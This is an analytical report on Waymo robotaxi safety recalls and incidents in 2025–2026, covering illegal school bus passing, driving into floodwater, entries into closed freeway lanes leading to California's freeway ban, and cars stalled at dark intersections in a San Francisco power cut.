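| Waymo | Citations linked to the recalled fault | September 25 to November 14, 2025 | 12 |
| Austin ISD | Violations on bus cameras | August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 |
| Austin ISD | Violations on bus cameras | August 19, 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Atlanta schools | Violations | May 2025 to January 2026 | 9 |
| NHTSA | Incidents identified in PE25013 | Not public | Confidential, most after November 17, 2025 |

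The figures reported in the press do not account for NHTSA's statement. The 19 Austin violations all happened before November 17. If NHTSA counted them, it must know of at least 20 incidents after that date, but Austin's public total rose by only about five.

Waymo may have told NHTSA about many incidents that have never become public. The agency's request covered any allegation Waymo knew of, including cars that passed a bus just as it began or finished loading. Another possibility is that NHTSA left out many of Austin's early cases. Bot Mutiny found only eight Austin citations listed in the filing and could not account for the difference.

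The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. Waymo's cars drove roughly 25 million miles between August 20 and November 17, 2025, and roughly 60 million more by the end of March 2026, so the later period could contain more incidents even if the cars had become much less likely to pass a stopped school bus on any given mile. Calculating a rate would require the dates of the incidents, which NHTSA has not released.

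Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". It also said it was open to further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*).

Waymo received no tickets in Austin between March and early November, a period with roughly 20 weeks of school. At the previous winter's pace, it would have received about 12. Every school bus in Austin has a camera, so the absence of tickets is unlikely to be luck. It would be weaker evidence in places where buses have no cameras, because a car can pass a bus there without getting a ticket.

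Waymo finished installing the recall remedy in November 2025, but the citations did not stop until about four months later. If Waymo is right that the problem has gone away, later changes to the software or to remote assistance probably explain much of the improvement. NHTSA can demand a new or broader recall if it finds that the original remedy was inadequate.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

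Peña said in January that Waymo was confident its "safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers", but he gave no figures. Before it decided on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, but the filing does not include those rates.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally. Blad cites a survey-based estimate from the national association of state school transportation directors that they do so 42 million times a year in the United States. On East Oltorf Street, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car.

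Koopman tested Waymo's claim with figures from Austin. The city had about 200 Waymo cars, which committed 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. Human drivers committed a little over 7,000 violations in an area with about 700,000 residents, which he put at roughly one for every 100 drivers. By that measure, Waymo's violation rate was about 12 times the human rate.

That overstates the gap, because a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car. In late 2025 Waymo had between 2,000 and 3,000 cars and drove about two million miles a week, or 650 to 1,000 miles per car. A private car that covers 12,000 miles a year averages about 230 miles a week. Per mile, Waymo was more like three or four times worse.

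Even after this adjustment, the comparison may be biased in Waymo's favor. Its cars drive late into the night, when no school buses are running, while commuters tend to drive when the buses are out. The 7,000 human violations may also cover a longer period than Waymo's 24, which would widen the gap.

Koopman also quoted Pickford's finding that about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. He took this as a sign that human drivers are more "trainable" than Waymo's software. The figure doesn't show that, because if about 1% of drivers got a ticket in a semester purely by chance, about 99% of those drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing from the first.

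He is more convincing when he treats the Waymo fleet as a single repeat offender. The cars run the same software, so what Waymo learns from one violation should reach all of them with the next update, but that took several months.

Waymo's cars were probably worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses in Austin in the autumn of 2025. If the company's statement about citations is complete, the cars may well have been better than human drivers since March 2026.

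A fair comparison of Waymo with human drivers would divide each group's violations by the number of times it encountered a stopped school bus. Bus cameras can't provide that number for human drivers, because they record only those who pass. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for its figures, including how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars have "thousands" of school bus encounters a week. If that means 5,000, and Austin's share of those encounters matches its share of the fleet, Waymo's cars there illegally passed about one in every 200 buses they encountered that autumn.

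## Cars that drove into floodwater

On the night of April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the current carried it into Salado Creek. The city's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain that day, WMMO (2026) reported. Waymo recovered the car on Friday, April 24, after park police let its crew onto the trail beside the creek. The recovery took most of the day, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Waymo's Safety Board decided that same Friday to recall the software in 3,791 cars.

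Waymo wrote in its recall filing with NHTSA that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and continued at reduced speed.

### A car that slowed but did not stop

The defect, as Waymo defined it, is that on "higher speed roadways" the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that might be impassable. Perception worked at least well enough that night to detect possible danger, and the failure was in how the software responded.

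Waymo did not say what speed limit makes a road "higher speed", and it left the "cause of the defect" field blank. It had traced the school bus fault to a recent release, but this recall covers software going back to March 2022, which suggests the behaviour was years old.

Some of Waymo's cars had already gotten stuck in floodwater in Phoenix with passengers aboard, including during a storm in September 2025 that led Waymo to pause service for three days. Traffic Technology Today reported that another empty car got stuck in high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive in San Antonio on April 4, 2026. Waymo's chronology in the filing starts on April 20 and omits these events. They may have happened on slower roads or for different reasons, but they gave Waymo some warning that its cars could end up in deep water.

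### Why stopping is also dangerous

A car that stops in a lane of a fast road may be hit from behind. At 40 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes on wet asphalt needs roughly 220 feet to stop, about twice the distance needed at 25 mph. In heavy rain at night, the driver may not realise in time that the car ahead has stopped.

Most of the water on a road during a storm is shallow. A robotaxi that stopped for all of it would create many hazards for every flood it avoided. In early May, a Waymo car stalled at water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin while, according to witnesses, human drivers in the next lane passed without difficulty.

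The software can err by stopping needlessly or by driving into deep water. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road, so it would make some sense to require stronger evidence of deep water before a car stops there. This may be why Waymo's cars behaved differently on such roads, although the company has not said so.

Slowing down helps in shallow water, where a fast car can aquaplane, but it does little in deep water, where a car can float at any speed. The Jaguars that Waymo used in San Antonio weigh about 2.2 tonnes and cover roughly 8 square metres, so one floats once about 28 cm of its body is under water. With about 14 cm of ground clearance, that happens in water roughly 42 cm (17 inches) deep. A current can push the car off the road in shallower water, because the tyres lose grip as the water supports more of the car's weight.

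### Why the sensors cannot easily measure depth

Waymo's cameras, lidar and radar mostly detect the surface of floodwater, and a few inches of water can look the same from above as a foot and a half. Muddy water hides the road from a camera, and at night the surface reflects headlights and street lamps. When a lidar pulse strikes calm water at a shallow angle, most of the light bounces away from the car. Rain or mud may scatter some of it back from the surface. Radar waves also reflect off the surface and don't reach the road underneath.

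If a car's map records the height of the road, and its sensors can detect where the water meets a kerb or a wall, the car could estimate the water's depth by subtracting the road's height from the water's height. This doesn't work if the flood has washed away part of the road, and it doesn't measure the current.

Human drivers often judge the depth of floodwater by watching how far it comes up the wheels of the car in front and whether that car gets through. Waymo's software already tracks the vehicles around it, so it could in principle do the same, but the company has not said whether it does.

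### The restriction that stood in for a fix

Waymo applied the interim remedy, a combination of weather controls and map changes, on the day of the flood. It described the aim as "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur". For example, the remedy could let the cars use a fast road through a low-lying area in dry weather but keep them off it when heavy rain is likely.

The filing mentions no change to what a car does once it reaches the water. That made the remedy quick, because software that stopped cars more readily would have needed testing, since it might also have stopped them at harmless puddles. But this kind of restriction protects a car only if Waymo knows in advance where the water will be.

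Waymo stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio. It first sent the cars out with trained specialists aboard. By May 13 the cars were driving themselves again, without passengers, according to Pope and Salazar (2026) in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles*. Riders were due back that week, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). But the service was still paused on May 21, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

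### Atlanta, one month later

On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo car drove into a flooded street and got stuck. Footage showed a car standing in water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the restrictions from the recall were in place, but that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. It called such alerts "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring, but evidently the other inputs did not lead it to take its cars off the streets in time. The company said it had to recover only one car and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid".

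One of the newspaper's own videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a Waymo that afternoon. Her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and her car got stuck three times:

- The car tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot. Knudsen said a customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it entered a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed. It jerked and stopped, then got out by itself after five or ten minutes.
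- Under a bridge near Mechanicsville, traffic was moving easily through the left lane. The Waymo chose the right lane, where the water was deeper, and an agent had to reverse it again.

The app estimated that roadside help would take 54 minutes. Knudsen left in an Uber with a human driver instead.

Her second stop does not fit the defect described in the recall, in which the car detected the water and slowed down. Her car apparently didn't slow at all, so the software had either missed the water or judged it shallow. If that is right, a final remedy that only made cars stop for the floods they detect would not have helped her. Her first stop was a different problem again, because the place where the car pulled over for safety was under water.

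Knudsen's account also seems to conflict with McNamara's statement that remote agents only advise the software. The agents may have only suggested that the car reverse, which would feel much the same to a passenger as remote driving. If they did more than that, Waymo has given its agents more control than McNamara described.

The newspaper asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, but Waymo didn't answer. Weather controls wouldn't protect against such a flood, so the car would have to assess the water on its own.

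The flash flood caught human drivers too. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reported that debris had clogged the storm drains on the Downtown Connector, the main freeway through Atlanta, and that several vehicles were submerged. But the traffic in the left lane under the bridge suggests that at least one Waymo handled the flood worse than the human drivers around it.

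### Pausing whole cities

Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after the flood. It also paused in Dallas and Houston because forecasters expected severe weather across Texas, Tolomia reported. Waymo paused service in Austin as well. Counts of the paused cities vary by day and source. *Waymo expands pause to four cities as robotaxis keep driving into floods* (O'Kane, 2026) reported four on May 21, while Transport Topics reported five and Semafor six.

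Waymo resumed service in Atlanta on May 27. The company said it had resumed in every paused city, but the Atlanta Journal-Constitution article that reported this still described San Antonio as paused. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, thought the return to Atlanta was premature and told the newspaper that companies should have to demonstrate safe driving in bad weather before they put driverless cars on the city's streets. Waymo's California permit covers all rain and largely leaves the company to decide whether its cars are ready to drive in bad weather.

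Waymo had used such pauses before the recall. On Christmas Day 2025, it briefly stopped Bay Area service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

| Date | Place | What happened | Pause in passenger service |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Phoenix | Cars with passengers got stuck in floodwater | 3 days |
| December 25, 2025 | Bay Area | Flash flood warning | Brief |
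| April 20, 2026 | San Antonio | Current swept an empty car into a creek | At least a month |
| May 20, 2026 | Atlanta | Several cars got stuck, and one needed recovery | 1 week |
| From about May 21, 2026 | Austin, Dallas, Houston | Forecast of severe storms | About a week or less |
| November 18, 2026 | Bay Area | Several cars stalled at flooded streets | Rest of the day |
| November 23, 2026 | Bay Area | Forecast of storms and very high tides | 2 days, then a gradual restart |

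### San Francisco in November

On the morning of November 18, 2026, a storm flooded streets across San Francisco. Waymo had reduced the number of cars on the road, as its approach called for, but did not pause the service until around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). By then, several cars had stalled.

One Waymo car had stopped on Oak Street at about 10:20, in front of water spouting from manhole covers. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that it blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. A bystander who filmed it said the water was shallower in that lane than in the other flooded lanes. Another car took an hour and a half to carry Edward Frazer from North Beach towards Mission Bay, and he said it pulled over at least ten times. He couldn't reach customer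 support, and guessed that too many riders were calling at once.

These cars caused trouble by stopping for water, the opposite of the mistake in San Antonio. The recall concerned faster roads, and the cars may always have stopped for water on ordinary city streets, so these incidents don't show that Waymo had made the software more cautious since April.

Some caution was justified that morning, because the water reached about three feet in part of the Mission District and firefighters rescued two people from cars elsewhere in the city. But the Oak Street car would have done less harm if it had turned onto another street before reaching the flood, or backed away afterwards.

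Five days later, Waymo paused service before the next storm arrived. On Sunday, November 22, it announced that the pause would begin at 4 a.m. on Monday, citing forecasts of severe rain and "historic King Tides", the highest tides of the year, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The city had also asked residents to avoid nonessential travel.

### What the pauses cost

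Waymo has not published how many hours or rides it has lost to floods, but we can make a rough estimate from its other figures. If California's 357,000 weekly rides in September were split between San Francisco and Los Angeles in proportion to the number of cars in each, the Bay Area had about 29,000 rides a day. At that rate, Waymo would have lost roughly 70,000 rides during the two November pauses, which lasted about two and a half days in total.

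The much longer pause in San Antonio probably lost Waymo fewer rides, because it had only dozens of cars there. At the fleet's average of about 130 rides per car per week, fifty cars would have given fewer than 30,000 rides in a month. Pausing San Francisco for every serious storm would cost Waymo much more revenue than pausing a small, new market.

Outsiders can't estimate how much the narrower restrictions disrupt riders' trips. When Waymo closes a fast road to its cars in the rain, some trips take longer and some destinations may become unreachable, but the service never officially stops.

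### No final remedy on record

Waymo was still working on the final remedy in late May, according to Carscoops' *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Stop Diving Into Floods*. The amended report that NHTSA required does not appear to be public as of early December 2026, more than seven months after the car went into the creek, though Waymo may have filed it. Waymo also began by restricting its cars in the recall over closed freeway lanes, but its report to NHTSA on that recall describes a software fix.

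Waymo has said it is working on "additional software safeguards" and on the cars' ability to "detect and avoid flash flood conditions". Avoiding a flood is harder than stopping for one, because the car has to recognise deep water early enough to leave the road or turn around, and then find a way out that isn't flooded.

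## Cars that drove into closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes or work zones at least 24 times between April and November 2026. The first 13 entries led to a recall in June and a software fix. The other 11 happened after the fix. By mid-November California had barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo had withdrawn them from freeways in the rest of the country.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
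|---|---|
| April 11 | One car passes ramp closure signs and enters a freeway work zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | Five more cars do the same in Phoenix |
| April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins its review, which leads to freeway restrictions |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | The committee restricts freeway driving again, this time in every market |
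| June 8 | The Safety Board decides on a recall (26E035) |
| June 16 | Waymo starts installing new software |
| June 25 | The cars begin to return to freeways |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software again; a car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| November 11 | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
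| November 17 | The order becomes public, and Waymo confirms a nationwide freeway pause |
| November 19 | Waymo files a second recall over closed lanes (26E086) |

### Six cars at closed ramps in Phoenix

The first of the six Phoenix entries happened on a Saturday, and the other five happened on a Sunday eight days later. In the recall filing that NHTSA published, Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into "pre-planned" work zones.

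Road agencies usually announce planned closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have marked the ramps as closed on its maps before any car set out. The cars would then not have needed to recognise the signs. In Phoenix, Waymo's information about closures did not keep the cars away from the ramps, and its software did not recognise the signs when the cars got there.

The Field Safety Committee began its review on April 20, nine days after the first car entered closed freeway lanes and one day after five more did. Waymo did not say whether those five cars used the same ramp or how much time passed between their arrivals. If they used the same ramp over several hours, a quick report from the first of the five could have stopped the other four.

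Waymo then suspended freeway driving in Phoenix, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The suspension was to last until the company had "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of freeway closures. Waymo did not mention new driving software at this stage. It seems to have attributed the entries mainly to a gap in its information about planned closures, and its cars kept driving on freeways in other cities.

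### Seven cars between the cones in the Bay Area

On Monday, May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove from an open freeway lane between the cones separating it from a closed lane, and entered an active work zone. Better information about closed ramps might not have helped, because the cars were already on a freeway that was partly open.

Just before his car entered the closed lanes, passenger Elliot Slade said, "the Waymo started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" because the lanes were all coming together (The Washington Times, 2026). His ride is presumably the one discussed in a video in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, in which a Bay Area couple say that their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police following. Wilkins writes that the car accelerated to dangerous speeds while police chased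 it.

The software probably did not treat the police car behind the Waymo as a response to the Waymo's driving. Waymo's later fix included a better response to emergency vehicles in work zones, which suggests that the earlier response was inadequate.

The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo could find and correct the root causes. It based the decision on the seven entries "and other events". Waymo did not describe those other events, so the real number of entries that spring may have been higher than 13.

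### Failing to see the work zone, and ranking it too low

Waymo's filing gives two reasons why a car might "enter and drive at speed" in a freeway work zone. The software could fail to recognise the zone, or recognise it but rank it below another hazard. Waymo attributed the Phoenix entries to the first cause. For the Bay Area entries, it joined the two causes with "and/or" and did not specify which applied to each car.

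Work zones are hard for the software to recognize because they change roads it has already mapped. Knutsson points out in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that lanes, cones and signs can change quickly. The car's map still shows an ordinary lane, and the closed lane may be empty, which makes it look safe to drive in. The software also has to treat a row of small, separate cones as a continuous barrier. Federal guidance allows crews on a 65 mph road to place cones up to 130 feet apart along a straight stretch, or about eight car lengths.

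The ranking problem can occur even when the software has recognised the cones. Driving software generally compares possible paths by giving each one penalties for its dangers. If staying beside a truck drifting out of its lane carried a penalty of 8, and moving between two cones into an empty lane carried a penalty of 5, the software would move between the cones. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its system weighs such dangers, but "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" describes an error of this kind.

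Slade's account fits the ranking problem quite well, because where lanes merge, other vehicles move in from the side and the coned-off lane is the only free space. But one passenger's impression can't establish what the software was calculating.

Waymo cannot solve the ranking problem by forbidding closed lanes outright, because an empty closed lane may be the best place to go if a truck is about to hit the car. The car should cross the cones if necessary to avoid a serious collision, but not to get away from ordinary merging traffic. After crossing, it should slow down and look for workers.

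The separate safety layer Thirumalai described, which blocks any path that would break traffic law, also failed to keep the cars out. It may have lacked the information that the lane was closed, or it may not treat a line of cones as an absolute limit, but Waymo hasn't said which.

### What Waymo changed in June

The recall covered 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system, all the cars able to drive on freeways without a human driver. It included software going back to March 2022, but Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. The fault may therefore have existed for years before many cars drove where it could occur.

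Waymo told Reuters that it had "identified an area of improvement" around freeway construction zones and had voluntarily restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026).

In the version of the filing that NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo described the remedy only in general terms and promised an update, although it had begun installing the new software the day before. The text may have been a few days old, since an acknowledgement letter from NHTSA (2026) dates Waymo's report to June 12. The amended filing of July 2 lists six changes. The second column of the table below matches each change with the spring events it could have helped to prevent or limit.

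| Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway work zones | Cars that did not notice a closure |
| Higher priority for work zones over other freeway hazards | Cars that crossed the cones to avoid something else |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a work zone | Cars that continued at speed after entering |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a work zone | The car that police followed |
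| Operational changes to identify planned work zones and reduce the chance of entry | The closed ramps in Phoenix |
| More remote assistance capability after a car enters a work zone | Cars that need help once inside |

The remedy was much broader than the measures Waymo had taken in April. It addressed both causes and was also meant to limit the danger from any car that still entered a closed lane. Lower speed is probably the most valuable of these limits. Collision energy rises with the square of the speed, so slowing from 65 to 30 mph removes nearly four fifths of it. Slowing is also safer in a closed lane than on a flooded road that is still open, because there should be little traffic behind to hit the car.

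But four or five of the six changes could fail if the software doesn't recognize a work zone. A car slows down, or responds better to a police car, only once it detects that it may be in one. Giving work zones a higher priority has no effect on a zone that the software has missed. Remote assistance may not help either, because it normally starts with a request from the car.

Only the operational changes can keep a car away from a closure regardless of what its sensors detect. But they apply only to planned work, so they wouldn't cover a lane that police close after a crash. They also depend on the road crew closing the announced lanes at the announced time.

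### Two dates for the return to freeways

Waymo wrote that it began resuming freeway driving on June 25, nine days after the first cars received the new software and 37 days after the suspension. All the affected cars had the update by June 29. Presumably only updated cars returned to freeways before then.

*Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29, almost five weeks later. California's ride figures also show the suspension ending in late July. The two dates probably refer to different stages. Waymo could have started in June with empty cars or its own employees and added paying passengers a month later, as it does in new cities.

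Waymo returned to freeways gradually, which gave it time to test the fix in real traffic. The accounts of its next recall mention no cars entering closed lanes before October, so at the end of September the fix would have appeared to work.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more did so on November 9, according to Rivers's account of the new recall in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing Wilkins quotes. The three cars that entered after the update drove into lanes "marked with cones as being closed for construction".

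The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the November 6 update was mainly meant to keep the cars away from closures, perhaps by choosing other routes, and did less to help them recognise closures. After the update, cars still entered closures three times within three days.

Press accounts disagree about the dates of some of these events. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that, according to the DMV, three cars drove into an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, placed the Burlingame entries in the previous week, which would fit November 9. Both dates involve three cars, so they could refer to a single event.

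Two separate events seem more likely. KQED probably used "last week" loosely, since it also placed the Interstate 280 incident in "last week", although the DMV dated it to Friday, November 6. If the events were separate, the three Burlingame cars are presumably among the eight that entered closed lanes by November 6, and the three cars of November 9 are additional. The total in the recall is 11 either way.

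Sources also differ on the size of the recall. Rivers gives 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, covering both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, a figure probably copied from the earlier June recall, which had the same number.

The inclusion of the sixth generation matters more than the difference in numbers. Waymo recalled only fifth-generation systems in June, but by November the company evidently thought its newest system could make the same kind of mistake, even though it uses different sensors in different vehicles.

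### Why the June fix did not hold

Waymo has not publicly explained why the problem recurred, but the wording of the two recalls suggests a possible reason. The June recall concerned "construction zones". The November recall concerns closed freeway lanes in general, which Waymo said a car may enter in "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Crews and police also close lanes because of crashes, debris or broken-down vehicles, and software that had learned to recognise construction could miss a closure with no workers, machines or construction signs.

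That cannot explain all the entries. On November 9, the cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction, and the DMV described the Burlingame closure as an active construction zone. Waymo had designed the June remedy for these situations.

Wilkins also quotes a description of the later defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, with no mention of other hazards taking priority. Waymo may have fixed the ranking problem in June but not the recognition problem, or it may just have described the defect more briefly the second time.

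The June fix does not seem to have made a large difference. Waymo's cars made 13 known entries into closed freeway lanes in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The fleet was driving about 50% more miles per week by the autumn, so entries per mile may have fallen. But Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage, and it had only partly restored its freeway network during the summer. If its cars were driving less on freeways than in spring, the rate per freeway mile could have stayed the same or risen.

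### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On November 6, a Waymo car in San Francisco caught up with California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, officers drive ahead of traffic to slow or stop it, often weaving from lane to lane with their lights flashing, so that crews can remove debris or begin work on the empty road ahead. Drivers are supposed to stay behind the patrol cars.

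The Waymo car tried to get past. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Potter describes a video, widely shared on social media the following week, in which an officer cuts across the car's path to slow it.

As in the closed-lane entries, the car treated space that was closed to it as free. But a traffic break has no cones or closure signs, and the closed area moves with the patrol cars. To respond correctly, the software has to recognize what the officers are doing. If it detects only slow vehicles with room beside them, it may pass them.

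The June remedy did not clearly cover this situation. Waymo had improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles when the cars detect that they may be in a work zone, but there was apparently no work zone on Interstate 280.

### California's order

On Wednesday, November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways". The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department announced the order the following Tuesday. The cars can still use surface streets, and Waymo can test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

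DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the department had found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where workers and equipment are present. The DMV also cited the Interstate 280 incident, but it based its finding on the work zone incursions.

After the seven entries on May 18, Waymo itself suspended freeway driving and decided when to resume. In November the DMV stepped in, apparently because the incidents had recurred. Groveman told KQED that the latest ones had come after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed those of May. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, also reports that the department reached its finding despite those measures.

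Before the order, Waymo set its own limits on freeway driving. Now the DMV decides when the cars can return, and Waymo must first show that it has taken "effective corrective actions". Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has given no timeline for its decision, and press accounts mention no numerical standard that Waymo has to meet.

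By November 17 Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The company said it did so to "evaluate our performance". The wider pause made sense because the cars run the same software everywhere and the first six entries were in Arizona.

Waymo filed the recall with NHTSA on November 19, eight days after the DMV's order, together with a separate recall over police hand signals. A company spokesperson called both recalls voluntary. In American recall practice, a recall is voluntary if NHTSA did not order it, even if another regulator acted first.

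### "Largely isolated incidents"

Waymo replied that the entries on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It called them "largely isolated incidents" and said it had taken public feedback seriously while working on fixes. When it announced the recall, it said nobody had reported a collision or injury from any of the closed-lane events.

No one was injured, possibly in part because the cars have a separate ability to detect people and objects in their path. But 11 entries are too few to show that the risk was low. If each had a one in ten chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 31% chance of no collisions in all 11. The actual chance is unknown and would depend on how close the workers were and how fast the cars were going.

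These entries also don't appear in the crash statistics Waymo usually cites in its defence, because those count collisions. Road workers depend on drivers to stay out of coned-off lanes. A car that enters one endangers them whether or not it hits anyone, and the DMV based its finding on that danger.

Whether the entries were isolated depends on the comparison. Waymo's fleet probably drove around 30 million miles during the 40 days in which the 11 entries happened, which works out at about one entry for every three million miles. Most trips, including most freeway trips, clearly passed without one. (The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, because much of that driving was on city streets.)

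The DMV's word for these incidents, "recurring", describes their history better than "isolated" does. Cars in two states made the same basic mistake in April, May, October and November. They continued to make it after a change to operations, a recall with a six-part remedy and a further software update.

Waymo reacted quickly each time. It suspended freeway driving the day after the May entries, and in November it went further than California required. Its judgement about when to return was less sound. It decided in June that its remedy was good enough, but 11 cars entered closed lanes within about three months of public riders returning to freeways.

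### The position in December 2026

As of early December, Waymo's driverless cars are off all US freeways. This is the recall's interim remedy, and Waymo was still working on a permanent one at the end of November, according to Rivers. Waymo has not announced a return date. Riders in the five affected markets can still take trips on surface streets, which will often be slower.

In Arizona, Florida and Texas, Waymo can probably decide for itself when to return, once it is satisfied with a new fix. In California, it also has to convince the DMV. Its two largest markets by number of cars, the Bay Area and Los Angeles, are both there.

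A period without incidents would not be convincing evidence on its own. After the June fix, Waymo's cars carried the public on freeways for about two months before the first incident listed in the new recall. Test drives with specialists at the wheel could easily go as long without a problem, especially if few of them pass a closure. Waymo would learn more by sending test cars to many different closures, including moving ones such as traffic breaks, and counting how often the software responds correctly without the specialist's help.

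## Cars that blocked streets in San Francisco and Atlanta

Most of the Waymo cars that disrupted streets in San Francisco and Atlanta would have caused little trouble on their own. Drivers can usually go around one car that stops for a few minutes, but dozens stopped in the same neighbourhood may leave no way around. That happened twice in San Francisco, during a power cut on December 20, 2025 and at the July 4 fireworks in 2026. In Atlanta, in May 2026, empty Waymo cars annoyed residents by driving through the same dead-end streets one after another.

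### The power cut of December 20, 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of those served by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at the dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross. Others stopped halfway across, and drivers had to swerve around them.

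The times below come from three sources. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the CPUC. SFMTA, which runs the city's Muni buses and trams, replied two weeks later with the police, fire and emergency departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Text messages between Mayor Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

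| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark traffic lights, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the San Francisco Chronicle that it is still carrying passengers |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote assistance rise well above their usual level |
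| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie texts Mawakana that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana replies that the locations Lurie listed are clear |

Waymo had about five hours between the first lights going dark and the surge in requests. Chinmay Jain, who manages the product team for the cars' driving behaviour, told city supervisors in March that PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo also preferred to let riders finish their trips. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure". The timeline supports his view, since Waymo kept taking passengers into the blackout after it had reached the company's own buildings.

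After Waymo suspended the service, its cars still had to park or return to a depot, many of them through the same dark intersections. This is probably why the city's reports peaked after 5:55.

### Why the cars asked before crossing

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as California law requires of any driver. The car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. Waymo introduced this check "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was small, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut.

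The check is sensible when a single light fails. A light that looks dark may be working but hidden from the cameras, or a police officer may be directing traffic. An agent can look at the images and tell within seconds what is happening.

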